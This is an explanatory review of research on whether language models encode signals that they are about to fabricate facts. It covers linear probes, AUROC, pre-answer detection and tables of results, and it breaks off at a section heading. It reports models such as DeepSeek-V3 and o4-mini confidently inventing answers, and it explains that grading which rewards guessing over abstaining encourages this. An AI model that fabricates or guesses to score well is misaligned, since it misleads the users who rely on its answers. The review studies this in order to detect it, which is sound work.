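# Can language models tell that they are about to fabricate, and how can they recover when they cannot?

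## What is a fabrication, and what would it mean for a model to have access to it?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of documents to predict which word is likely to come next, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Most of what it writes is fluent, and much of it is right. But some of it has no basis, such as an invented date, court case or scientific reference, and is written in the same tone as the true sentences around it. Researchers mostly call this hallucination, and a few prefer confabulation. Fabrication means content that a model presents as fact without knowledge or evidence for it.

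In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The question is whether anything inside the model differed between those three answers and a correct answer about Einstein's birthday, and whether the model could have used that difference.

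### How a model writes an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers, then recomputes the list in a series of steps called layers. These lists are called activations, or hidden states. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a study of error detection in mixed Hindi and English, stored 29 lists for each token it examined in the small model Qwen2.5-7B and 33 in Llama-3.1-8B, one per layer plus one for the raw input. Within a layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens, but not later ones, to a token's list. Nobody writes these computations by hand. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a model performs billions of them for each word, and its developers do not understand how it does most of what it does.

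The last layer's list, at the last token so far, yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program draws one token according to those probabilities (or simply takes the likeliest), adds it to the text and starts again. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of the same work, write the probability of a whole passage as the product of these steps:

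$$\hat{p}(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_n) = \prod_i \hat{p}(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

No term in this product represents whether the text is true. Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of France, and "Paris" gets a probability of 0.98. Another asks for the birthplace of someone the training text hardly mentions, and the probability is spread over dozens of towns, the most likely of which gets 0.06. The model draws a word the same way in both cases, and the reader sees only that word. Someone who could see the probabilities would have a hint that the second answer may be fabricated, but an imperfect one, because a spread-out distribution can also mean that a true answer has many good phrasings.

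### Lies, slips and lucky guesses

A liar knows the right answer and says something else in order to mislead. A model would be doing something comparable if its answer contradicted information it could readily have produced. In the birthday case, as far as anyone can tell, the model had no right answer to withhold. Researchers looking for lies can check whether what a model writes conflicts with what it has stored, but to find fabrications they have to check whether a stored answer is missing.

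In a reasoning slip, the model has the information it needs but processes it incorrectly. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. They count this as a hallucination too, although the word is in the prompt. The model makes this error because it receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens (D/EEP/SEE/K, in their illustration) rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps, spells the word and arrives at 1. Extra work on the same information fixes a slip like this, but it can't produce a birthday that the training text never contained.

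A guess that happens to be correct is still a fabrication by definition, because it comes from the same process as the wrong guesses. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a guessed birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. A grader will mark a lucky guess correct, and detectors learn from graders' marks. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice as comparing the model's response with the true answer. The resulting label noise is negligible for birthdays but not for yes-or-no questions, where a blind guess is right half the time.

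Cheang and colleagues also describe a borderline case, in which a model says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The model has plenty stored about Obama, including a strong link to Chicago, and that link leads it to the wrong answer. By contrast, a model that completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" has nothing stored about her. Whether the Chicago answer lacks "knowledge" is debatable, and the position one takes affects what a detector can find.

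### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues locate the cause in both stages of training. For pretraining, the fitting of a model to raw text, they compare writing with an easier task, that of sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can do this sorting if one picks a threshold and calls everything above it valid. They then prove that

$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

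where err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err with the subscript "iiv" (for "is it valid") is its error rate at sorting, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. Spelling follows patterns, so the sorting is easy and misspellings are rare. Birthdays follow none, and each person has 364 wrong ones. In a stylised setting the floor on errors is roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the text contains no mistakes.

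Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". Grading works against it. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an abstention, so that a guess with any chance of success has the better expected score. Of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining. Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to charge t/(1−t) points for a mistake. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect

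$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which exceeds zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a mistake costs three points.

The journal version compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models answer first with no stated scoring rule, then with an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers earn credit.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
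|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without a rule, o4-mini answers more questions correctly but makes nearly four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini had been right on about 43% of the questions it chose to answer. When the instruction turned its abstentions into guesses (bottom row), it gained about 6 percentage points of correct answers and 56 of wrong ones, so fewer than one in ten of the new guesses was right. The model had therefore sorted the questions fairly well, either in its activations or in the reasoning it writes before replying, and the instruction overrode that sorting. This makes a fabricated answer weak evidence that the model had no signal that it lacked the knowledge. The sorting does have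 limits. Kalai and colleagues also ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with stated penalties of three and nine points per error, and all four scored below zero, which is worse than never answering.

The two papers argue that benchmark scores shape what developers train, but they do not measure how strongly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so training on their ratings also rewards a plausible invention over an admission of ignorance. Alongside the incentive account, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a more pessimistic result, a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise answers "I don't know" never hallucinates.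 The two positions are probably compatible, because Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any mismatch with the true answer, which would seem to include "I don't know".

### One invented answer, step by step

Orla Tenniswood is a made-up botanist who represents any real person who barely appears in the training text. A user asks the model where she was born, and it replies, "Orla Tenniswood was born in Kendal, Westmorland, where her father kept a pharmacy."

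1. The model reads the name. In the account of factual recall that Cheang and colleagues take over from Geva and colleagues, the early layers build up a representation of the person out of whatever the model has stored. For Barack Obama that is a great deal, for Orla Tenniswood next to nothing.
2. The model processes the last token of the prompt. Attention in the middle layers carries what there is about the person to this position. No part of the answer exists yet, and the reply could still be "I don't know".
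3. The model chooses the first committing word, "Kendal". The upper layers extract a birthplace from the material that has arrived, good or bad, and the sampling step picks a town. The words "Orla Tenniswood was born in" assert nothing false by themselves, but they have already made an abstention an unlikely continuation.
4. The model writes the rest of the false detail. "Kendal" is now part of the text to continue, and "Westmorland" follows with high probability because that is the county where Kendal historically lay. Token probabilities can look healthy here although the claim is baseless.
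5. The model reads the finished answer back. The last token can draw on the whole answer through attention, or a new prompt can ask for a check.

Researchers usually take their measurements at the last prompt token or after the answer. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* uses the earlier position to test whether the model already encodes a sign that it may be about to hallucinate, and the later one to test whether the representation of the completed answer encodes its faithfulness. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) makes the same division and calls the positions "to-be-generated" and "second-last-token". The very end of a response may be a poor place to measure, however. Orgad and colleagues found that information about truthfulness concentrates at the tokens that state the answer. Models often state it early, so *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*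 (2026), which relies on this finding, measures at the end of the first sentence instead.

Before the answer exists there is no true or false sentence to detect, so a detector at the last prompt token has to predict something else. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) defines the target as the model's risk of error over all the answers it might give to prompt x:

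$$p^* = \sum_a p_\theta(a \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{incorrect}(a)]$$

If Tenniswood were born in Kendal, and the model would name Kendal 6% of the time and a wrong town otherwise, the risk would be 0.94. It would still be 0.94 when the model said "Kendal" and a grader marked the answer correct.

### Probes and AUROC

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as an error, from a model's activations. The simplest kind is linear. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, write it as

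$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

Here **h** is the list of numbers for token i at one chosen layer. The probe multiplies each number by a weight from **w**, adds up the results and a constant b, and uses σ to convert the total to a value between 0 and 1. Training on labelled examples adjusts the weights and the constant but not the model. For labels, Obeso and colleagues had a second model with web search mark each name, date or citation as supported or not; a human annotator agreed with it on 84% of a sample of 50. A probe that works shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not whether the model uses it.

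AUROC, often shortened to AUC, is the chance that a detector gives a random fabricated case a higher score than a random correct one. Suppose three fabricated answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The 0.9 is higher than all three correct scores, and the 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than two, so the fabricated answer scores higher in seven of the nine pairs and the AUROC is 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, so a high AUROC does not mean that a score of 0.9 stands for a 90% risk. AUROC also does not determine what score should be high enough to flag an answer. In this example, a threshold of 0.5 catches two fabrications and flags one correct answer.

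### Four kinds of signal

A decodable signal is information about a fabrication that an outside observer can read from the model's activations. In long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe by Obeso and colleagues detected invented entities with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. The information the probe picked up did not stop Llama from writing the invented entities.

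A signal is used if it changes what the model does. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues found directions in the activations that detect whether a model recognises a name, and could use them to steer the model into refusing to answer. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude declines to speculate by default and answers only when something inhibits that default. A model can use such a signal without being able to report it. For example, it might refuse every question about Orla Tenniswood and then, if a user asks why, produce a stock sentence about limited training data that has no connection with the direction that caused the refusals.

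A signal is reportable if the model can put it into words when asked. Obeso and colleagues test this in one of their comparisons by prompting the model to judge whether a sentence from its own output contains a hallucination. Even an accurate judgment comes after "Kendal" is already in the text, so the signal is reportable but late. The model may also reach its judgment just by rereading the sentence, so testing introspection requires separate experiments.

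A timely signal is available before the model chooses the fabricated words. A probe at the last prompt token can supply one even if the model neither uses it nor could report it, so the four kinds do not build on one another in order. It is harder to say whether probes that run during writing are timely. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) argues that there is a window for detection because a token's activations exist before the program commits the token to the output. This is true of the activations from which the program draws the token. In the formula of Obeso and colleagues, though, **h** belongs to the token itself, so the score for "Kendal" is available only once the model has chosen "Kendal". That is too late to prevent the word but early enough to prevent the later mention of the pharmacy, and a system that briefly holds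 back its output could keep both from the user. The margin can be very small because, as Obeso and colleagues note, the only wrong token in "born in 2002" may be the final "02".

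## Is there a signal of fabrication before or while the words are produced?

There is a signal of fabrication, and researchers can read part of it before the answer begins. In tests of five small models on short questions, the best probe that used only the prompt gave a higher error score to a question the model would get wrong than to one it would get right between 59% and 86% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. Probes that score each name in a long answer do somewhat better, but they give their score just after the model has chosen the word.

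### How researchers build a probe

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* follows the usual recipe in a plain form:

1. Collect answers. The study put 5,674 questions, each with a passage to answer from, to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models always took the likeliest next token.
2. Label them. A program compared the words of each answer with those of a reference answer. It marked the answer faithful if the overlap score, which runs from 0 to 1, was at least 0.5, and hallucinated otherwise.
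3. Take the activations. Each model read the prompt and its own answer once more, and the program stored the list of numbers at every layer for two tokens, the last of the prompt and the last of the answer.
4. Fit the weights. For every combination of layer and token, a standard procedure called logistic regression looked for the weights that best separate the two kinds of answer.
5. Test the probe on answers that played no part in the fitting.

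Measurements at the last prompt token show the model's state before it answered, even when the model is rereading the finished text. Attention never adds information from later tokens, so the model computes the same values at that token as it did before the answer existed.

Step 4 is easiest to follow with small numbers. In Llama-2-7B, an older model from Meta, each list has 4,096 entries. Suppose it had three, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, and the probe currently had the weights 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4 and the constant −0.5. The total is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6, which the function σ turns into a probability of 0.65 that the answer is fabricated. The procedure compares this estimate with the label y (1 for fabricated, 0 for correct) by computing a loss:

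$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[\,y \log \hat{p} + (1-y)\log(1-\hat{p})\,\right]$$

The loss is 0.44 if the answer was fabricated and 1.04 if it was correct. Fitting adjusts the weights to minimize the total loss over all the examples. Some researchers replace the weighted sum with a small neural network. In the Hindi-English study, the network rarely did much better, and it did far worse in some conditions where one kind of label was scarce.

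A probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may not be fabrication. By the study's labels, Mistral-7B answered 61% of the English questions faithfully but fewer than 1% of the Hindi ones. One possible reason is that the model answered Hindi questions correctly but in English, so its answers shared no words with the Hindi reference answers. If that happened often, some of the probes learned to predict which language the model would answer in.

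### Before the first word of the answer

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, gave Llama-2-7B 15 kinds of task from more than 700 datasets, including question answering, translation and number conversion. A small neural network, given the activation at the last token of the query, predicted whether the response would be a hallucination with an average accuracy of 84%. Accuracy was 96% on number conversion and 74% on dialogue. They labelled a response faithful if three automatic measures of quality were all favourable, and hallucinated if all three were unfavourable. This rule gives no label when the measures disagree, so the test probably left out the cases that are hardest to classify.

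Some of that accuracy does not require information about the model's internal state. Ji and colleagues also tried a much cruder predictor, the probability the model assigns to the wording of the query. It was right 92% of the time on turning data into text and 50% of the time on translation. They then used the activations of a different model, Mistral-7B, to predict Llama's hallucinations, and accuracy on question answering fell only from 82.6% to 81.0%. Mistral has no access to what Llama has stored, so a large part of the signal is probably the difficulty of the question, which can be detected from any similar model's activations. The signal also depends on the task. A network trained on translation was right only 37.5% of the time on question answering.

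Each query in that experiment had one label, from one response. But a model that draws its words at random can get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* therefore trains its probe to predict the model's expected error rate. For each question the model writes ten answers, drawing words from its unaltered probabilities, and a program checks them against the reference. If seven of the ten are wrong, the target is

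$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{incorrect}(a_j)] = 0.7$$

The older method looks only at the model's most likely answer and records a 1 or a 0. The paper proves that the average over samples is correct in expectation and varies less than any other estimate with that property. Even with ten samples, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.14 if the true risk is 0.7. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, a probe for Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.52 with three samples per question, 0.54 with five and 0.58 with ten.

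The paper also changes what the probe reads. It takes all the prompt tokens at one layer and forms a weighted average of their activations:

$$\bar{\mathbf{h}} = \sum_j \alpha_j \mathbf{h}_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}^\top \mathbf{h}_j)}{\sum_k \exp(\mathbf{q}^\top \mathbf{h}_k)}$$

The probe learns the list of numbers **q** along with its other weights, and **q** determines which tokens count most. An ordinary linear probe then turns the average into a risk. The same design can also be applied to the answer's tokens to detect fabrication after the answer is written, so the paper can compare the two positions directly. The table gives the AUROC before and after the answer. SQuAD and Natural Questions are sets of questions about Wikipedia passages.

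| Model | SQuAD, before / after | Natural Questions, before / after | HotpotQA, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.69 / 0.80 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.63 / 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.59 / 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.86 / 0.88 | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.65 / 0.73 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.63 / 0.69 |

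Waiting for the answer raises the probe's score by an average of about 0.04 on SQuAD, almost nothing on Natural Questions and 0.07 on HotpotQA, so most of what a probe can detect about a short answer is available before the model starts it. Some of the scores are weak, though. On HotpotQA with Qwen2.5-7B, the probe scored 0.59, slightly below the 0.60 of a control that used only the number of words in the question and passage. Asking the models in advance whether they could answer did little better than guessing, with scores between 0.48 and 0.61.

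All of these prompts contain the passage and tell the model to answer from it. Many of the errors must be misreadings, which are closer to slips than to fabrications. A question about Orla Tenniswood, the made-up botanist, is different because the model knows nothing about her. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* comes closer to that situation with TriviaQA, general-knowledge questions that its models answered from memory. For three sizes of Qwen3, a linear probe at the end of the answer reached an AUROC of about 0.76. The paper's own method inserts a few extra lists of numbers into the input and trains them together with the probe. This method, applied before the answer, beat the ordinary probe applied afterwards in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. However, the inserted numbers change what the model computes, so the method may partly produce the information it finds.

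For each of three models, the Hindi-English study trained probes on English or Hindi questions and tested them on questions that mixed the two languages. In all six cases, the probe at the last answer token scored higher (0.92 to 0.99) than the one at the last prompt token (0.88 to 0.95). These are the highest scores reported here, but the doubt about the labels applies fully to them.

A probe applied before the answer should usually do worse than one applied afterward, for a mathematical reason. Suppose a model had exactly a 0.5 risk of fabricating on every question. A perfect probe on the prompt would give every question the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5, while a perfect detector that sees the answers could still reach 1.0. The earlier probe can only distinguish risky questions from safe ones, because the prompt doesn't determine which tokens will be randomly drawn. If the program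 always takes the most likely token, as in the Hindi-English study, the prompt fixes the whole answer and this limit disappears. The earlier probe still has a practical disadvantage, because the model has not yet done the computation for the later words.

In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection*, probes on the prompt scored surprisingly high, 0.84 to 0.93, on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with passages. A model that leans towards "yes" would make most of its errors on questions whose answer is "no", so a probe that extracted the right answer from the passage could predict those errors without measuring uncertainty. This possible explanation need not apply to the paper's other results, where the answers are names and phrases.

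For longer texts, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, predicted how unfaithful a summary would be from the model's activations on the article alone. They had Gemma 2B-IT, a small model from Google, summarise 1,006 articles, and a rating model scored each summary from 0 (faithful) to 1. They passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses them as a combination of a few features out of 16,384, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The features at layer 11 explained 27% of the variation in the scores and correctly predicted whether a summary would fall above or below the median 73% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Switching off the ten most predictive features lowered the average score of the worst quarter of the summaries from 0.91 to 0.72. Selection may explain some of that drop, because summaries picked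 for being the worst may improve under almost any change.

The most informative layer differs between these experiments. Ji and colleagues found the most signal in the deepest layers, whereas the probes on SQuAD and the other passage questions did best at intermediate layers. In Gemma 2B-IT, features from layer 11 were predictive but those from layer 18 were not. The probes also transfer poorly between datasets. When *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* trained probes on two of its three datasets and tested them on the third, none exceeded 0.63. Anyone using such a probe therefore has to fit it to the model and the kind of question.

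### During the writing

*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection* also tested its probes on RAGTruth, a collection of long answers based on documents. They scored 0.56 to 0.67 before the answer and 0.56 to 0.65 after it. Even an accurate score for a whole page would be of little use, because most of the page may be right. The alternative is to score each token as it appears.

CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, did this for summaries of news articles, conversational replies based on a given sentence, and restaurant descriptions based on a list of attributes, all of which can be checked against a source. Llama-2-13b wrote the texts. Three people marked the smallest stretches that would have to change for the text to match its source, and a token counted as hallucinated if two of them had marked it. They judged whether the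 source supported the text, not whether the text was true. In the paper's example, the source mentions a Nubian goat and the summary calls the Nubian a British breed, which is correct but counts as a hallucination because it isn't in the source.

Their simplest probe scores each token from that token's own activation. Another version averages the activations of all the answer tokens so far. For whole responses, they measured detection with F1, which combines the share of hallucinations that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

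| Detector | News summaries | Replies | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip with the best possible bias | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| ChatGPT as judge | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Combined probes from all layers | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The coin baseline scores well on replies because 70% of them contain something unsupported. The probes clearly beat it on every task. They also beat a human expert, but that result is less striking because the annotators agreed with one another only moderately, and a probe trained on thousands of their judgments can learn their habits. When scored on marked stretches of text, the expert did better than the probes on replies (0.84 against 0.81) and matched them on restaurant descriptions.

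The probes generalized poorly. A probe trained on the model's own errors in news summaries scored 0.17 on summaries with errors inserted by hand. Probes also failed to transfer between the three tasks. CH-Wang and colleagues say that each probe may have learned peculiarities of its dataset, and that there may be no common hallucination signal.

Obeso and colleagues checked long answers against information on the web instead of a source text. They used 2,280 existing prompts and wrote about ten times as many new ones, which ask for explanations of a topic, biographies, citations and accounts of court cases. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled the answers. Names for which it found too little information also counted as hallucinated, so a real but obscure person could be mislabelled. To test the labelling, the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages.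 Claude caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered entities. Labelling errors at this rate affect both the probes' training and their scores.

Only part of a marked phrase may be wrong, so part of the loss trains the probe to give a high score to at least one token of an invented entity and a low score to every token of a genuine one. In testing, an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. The table below shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B, the larger of the two main models. Entropy measures how widely the model's next-token probabilities are spread, and the last column gives the share of hallucinations that the linear probe catches when allowed to wrongly flag 10% of the correct cases.

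| Test | Entropy, AUROC | Linear probe, AUROC | Linear probe, share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 65% |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 65% |
| Short trivia answers (TriviaQA) | 0.84 | 0.95 | 86% |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 69% |

The probe was trained on no examples from HealthBench or MATH, yet it did about as well on HealthBench as on the kind of long answers it had learned from. Results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B, which has roughly a ninth as many parameters. In the 8B model, however, probes trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind on long answers, no matter how many examples they had.

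A probe with an AUROC of 0.87 still makes many mistakes in use. In an answer with 50 names and dates, five of them invented, the linear probe at the setting in the table would catch about three of the invented ones. It would also flag four or five of the 45 genuine ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

Obeso and colleagues raised the AUROC on long answers to 0.90 with adapters, small trainable additions to the model's weights. This figure shows how good a detector can become, but the adapters change the model's activations. The linear probe leaves the model unchanged, so its 0.87 is better evidence of how much the original model had encoded. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, report that a small neural network does better than a linear probe on long answers by Qwen2.5-7B, with 0.95 against 0.90. But they give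 identical figures, to four digits, for AUROC and accuracy, which are different quantities, so at least one of the columns is probably wrong.

A good part of the signal these probes pick up is probably a reader's assessment of the text, which improves with how much the reader knows, rather than the model's private doubt as it writes. Obeso and colleagues trained a detector on each of five models and tested it on answers that the other four had written. The AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on answers from the detector's own model. When a model reads a name that another model chose, the detector's score cannot reflect its own uncertainty about choosing that name. CH-Wang and colleagues had a similar result when they ran their 13-billion-parameter model's answers through a smaller and a larger model from the same family and found no significant difference in detection. *Prompt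 Embedding Probes (PEP)* found that detectors generally did best on their own model's answers, but that the largest model was typically the best detector whichever model had written the answers.

### Which activation, and when

A model computes the activation at a token only after that token is in its input, and it uses that activation to choose the next token. If the model invents the birthplace in "Orla Tenniswood was born in Kendal", a probe at "in" can therefore give a warning before the model writes "Kendal", whereas a probe at "Kendal" runs too late to prevent the error.

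| Work | Activations behind the score | When the score is available |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Last token of the query | Before the answer |
| Suresh and colleagues | All tokens of the article | Before the summary |
| *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* | All prompt tokens, or all answer tokens | Before the answer, or after it |
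| *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* | Last prompt token, or last answer token | Before the answer, or after it |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | The token itself, in some versions with earlier answer tokens | Just after the token |
| Obeso and colleagues | Each token of the name, with the highest score counting | After the first token of the name at the earliest, after the last at the latest |
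| Liang and Wang | Each token itself | Just after the token |
| *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* | The activations that produced each answer token, all together | After the answer |

The last entry needs explaining because it is the paper that argues for a window before each token. It pairs each answer token with the activation from which the model chose it, and that activation exists before the token does. But its detectors use up to 96 positions at once, and the simplest one averages over every layer and position before making a prediction. Its results therefore apply to finished answers, and the paper presents early detection as a possibility it has not fully worked out.

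Names often consist of several tokens, so the detectors of Obeso and colleagues could flag a name before it is complete. If the model writes "Kendal" as "Kend" and "al", a high score on "Kend" comes before "al" is written. That may be early enough to stop the full name from appearing, but the model has already chosen the name by then. The published AUROC can't show how often a name is flagged early, because it counts a high score on the last token just as much as one on the first.

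To give a warning before the name is written, a probe would have to be trained on shifted labels, so that the activation at "in" carries the label of "Kendal". Like a probe on the prompt, it could estimate how likely the next word is to be wrong but not which town the model will sample. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that the sign of a coming hallucination may already be present in the tokens before it, or the model may compute it only later, as it processes what it has just written and detects that the text has departed from its source. In the second case, no earlier reading would help. Probes on prompts show that at least part of the signal comes early for short answers, but they do not settle how often each case occurs in the middle of a long text.

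## Do these signals track falsehood, or only missing knowledge?

These signals mostly track missing knowledge. On short factual questions, probes are good at detecting answers that the model made up without relevant knowledge, but poor at detecting wrong answers that come from something it learned. A different model that only reads the text can often detect the same errors, so it is also unclear how much of the signal is specific to the model that wrote the answer.

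### Wrong answers with and without a learned association

Cheang and colleagues wanted to separate errors that rest on a learned link, like "Obama was born in Chicago", from errors that do not, like "Brenda Johnston was born in Portland". A grader marks both simply as wrong, so they measured how much each answer depended on the person's name. They took 12,293 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had two models complete sentences about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. For each wrong answer they did the following:

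1. Record the probability that the model gives to every possible next token.
2. Run the model again with attention to the name blocked, so that what it has stored about the person cannot reach the point where it picks the answer.
3. Measure how far the two sets of probabilities differ.
4. Compare the result with the average for correct answers. An error above that average counts as associated, and any other error as unassociated.

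The measure in step 3 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set of probabilities, P and Q, with their average M:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

The divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they share no token. If blocking the name lowers "Chicago" from 0.9 to 0.1, and one other city has the rest of the probability both before and after, the divergence is 0.53. If "Portland" only falls from 0.06 to 0.05, and the other towns rise in proportion, it is below 0.001.

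LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors, so about one error in six was associated. The cut-off is strict because it is the average for correct answers. Some correct answers must fall below it, and an error that depended moderately on the name still counts as unassociated.

The activations at the end of the prompt differ between the two groups of errors. Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In the early layers, the activations for any two prompts have a similarity of about 0.9, because the prompts share most of their wording. By layer 25, the similarity has dropped to about 0.2 among correct answers, because the activations now contain information about each person, and it is just as low among associated errors. Among unassociated errors it is still about 0.5. Their activations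 contain little information about the person, so they remain similar to each other, and a probe can learn to recognise them. The table gives the AUROC of several detectors on LLaMA-3-8B for separating each group of errors from correct answers.

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activation at the end of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
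| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

At one typical threshold, detection caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers. At the same threshold, it caught 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. A count of page views (last row of the table) requires no access to the model, yet it detects unassociated errors almost as well as the best probe.

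Page views work because the model has stored little about obscure people. In the least-viewed third of the popularity scale, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors, compared with 34% and 14% in the most-viewed third. Associated errors therefore rise from about 1% to 29% of all errors. Users probably ask more about well-known people, so associated errors, which are hard to detect, may be more common in practice than one in six. Larger models store something about more people, which could raise the share further, but Cheang and colleagues tested only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

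They also trained LLaMA to refuse. In one version, they paired 1,000 unassociated errors with refusals and kept 1,000 correct answers as they were. The model then refused 82% of new questions on which it would have made an unassociated error. But it refused only 28% of those on which it would have made an associated error, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of those it would have answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, the model still refused only 33% of new questions that led to such errors.

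Part of this result follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They selected associated errors for their dependence on the name, and correct answers depend on it too. They acknowledge this, and they show that corrupting the activations at the name or at the last token disrupts associated errors and correct answers about equally, although the sorting did not use these activations. The sorting also did not guarantee that a trained probe would find so little else to distinguish the two. The probe's score of 0.69 is clearly above guessing (95% interval 0.66 to 0.72), so the activations contain a weak trace of the mistake.

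Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the probe is for. The Portland answer is a fabrication by any definition, and probes detect it well. If the Chicago answer counts as misapplied knowledge rather than fabrication, then probes detect fabrication fairly well but falsehood badly. A user who wants to know whether the answer is right needs a probe that detects falsehood.

### Confident mistakes about things the model knows

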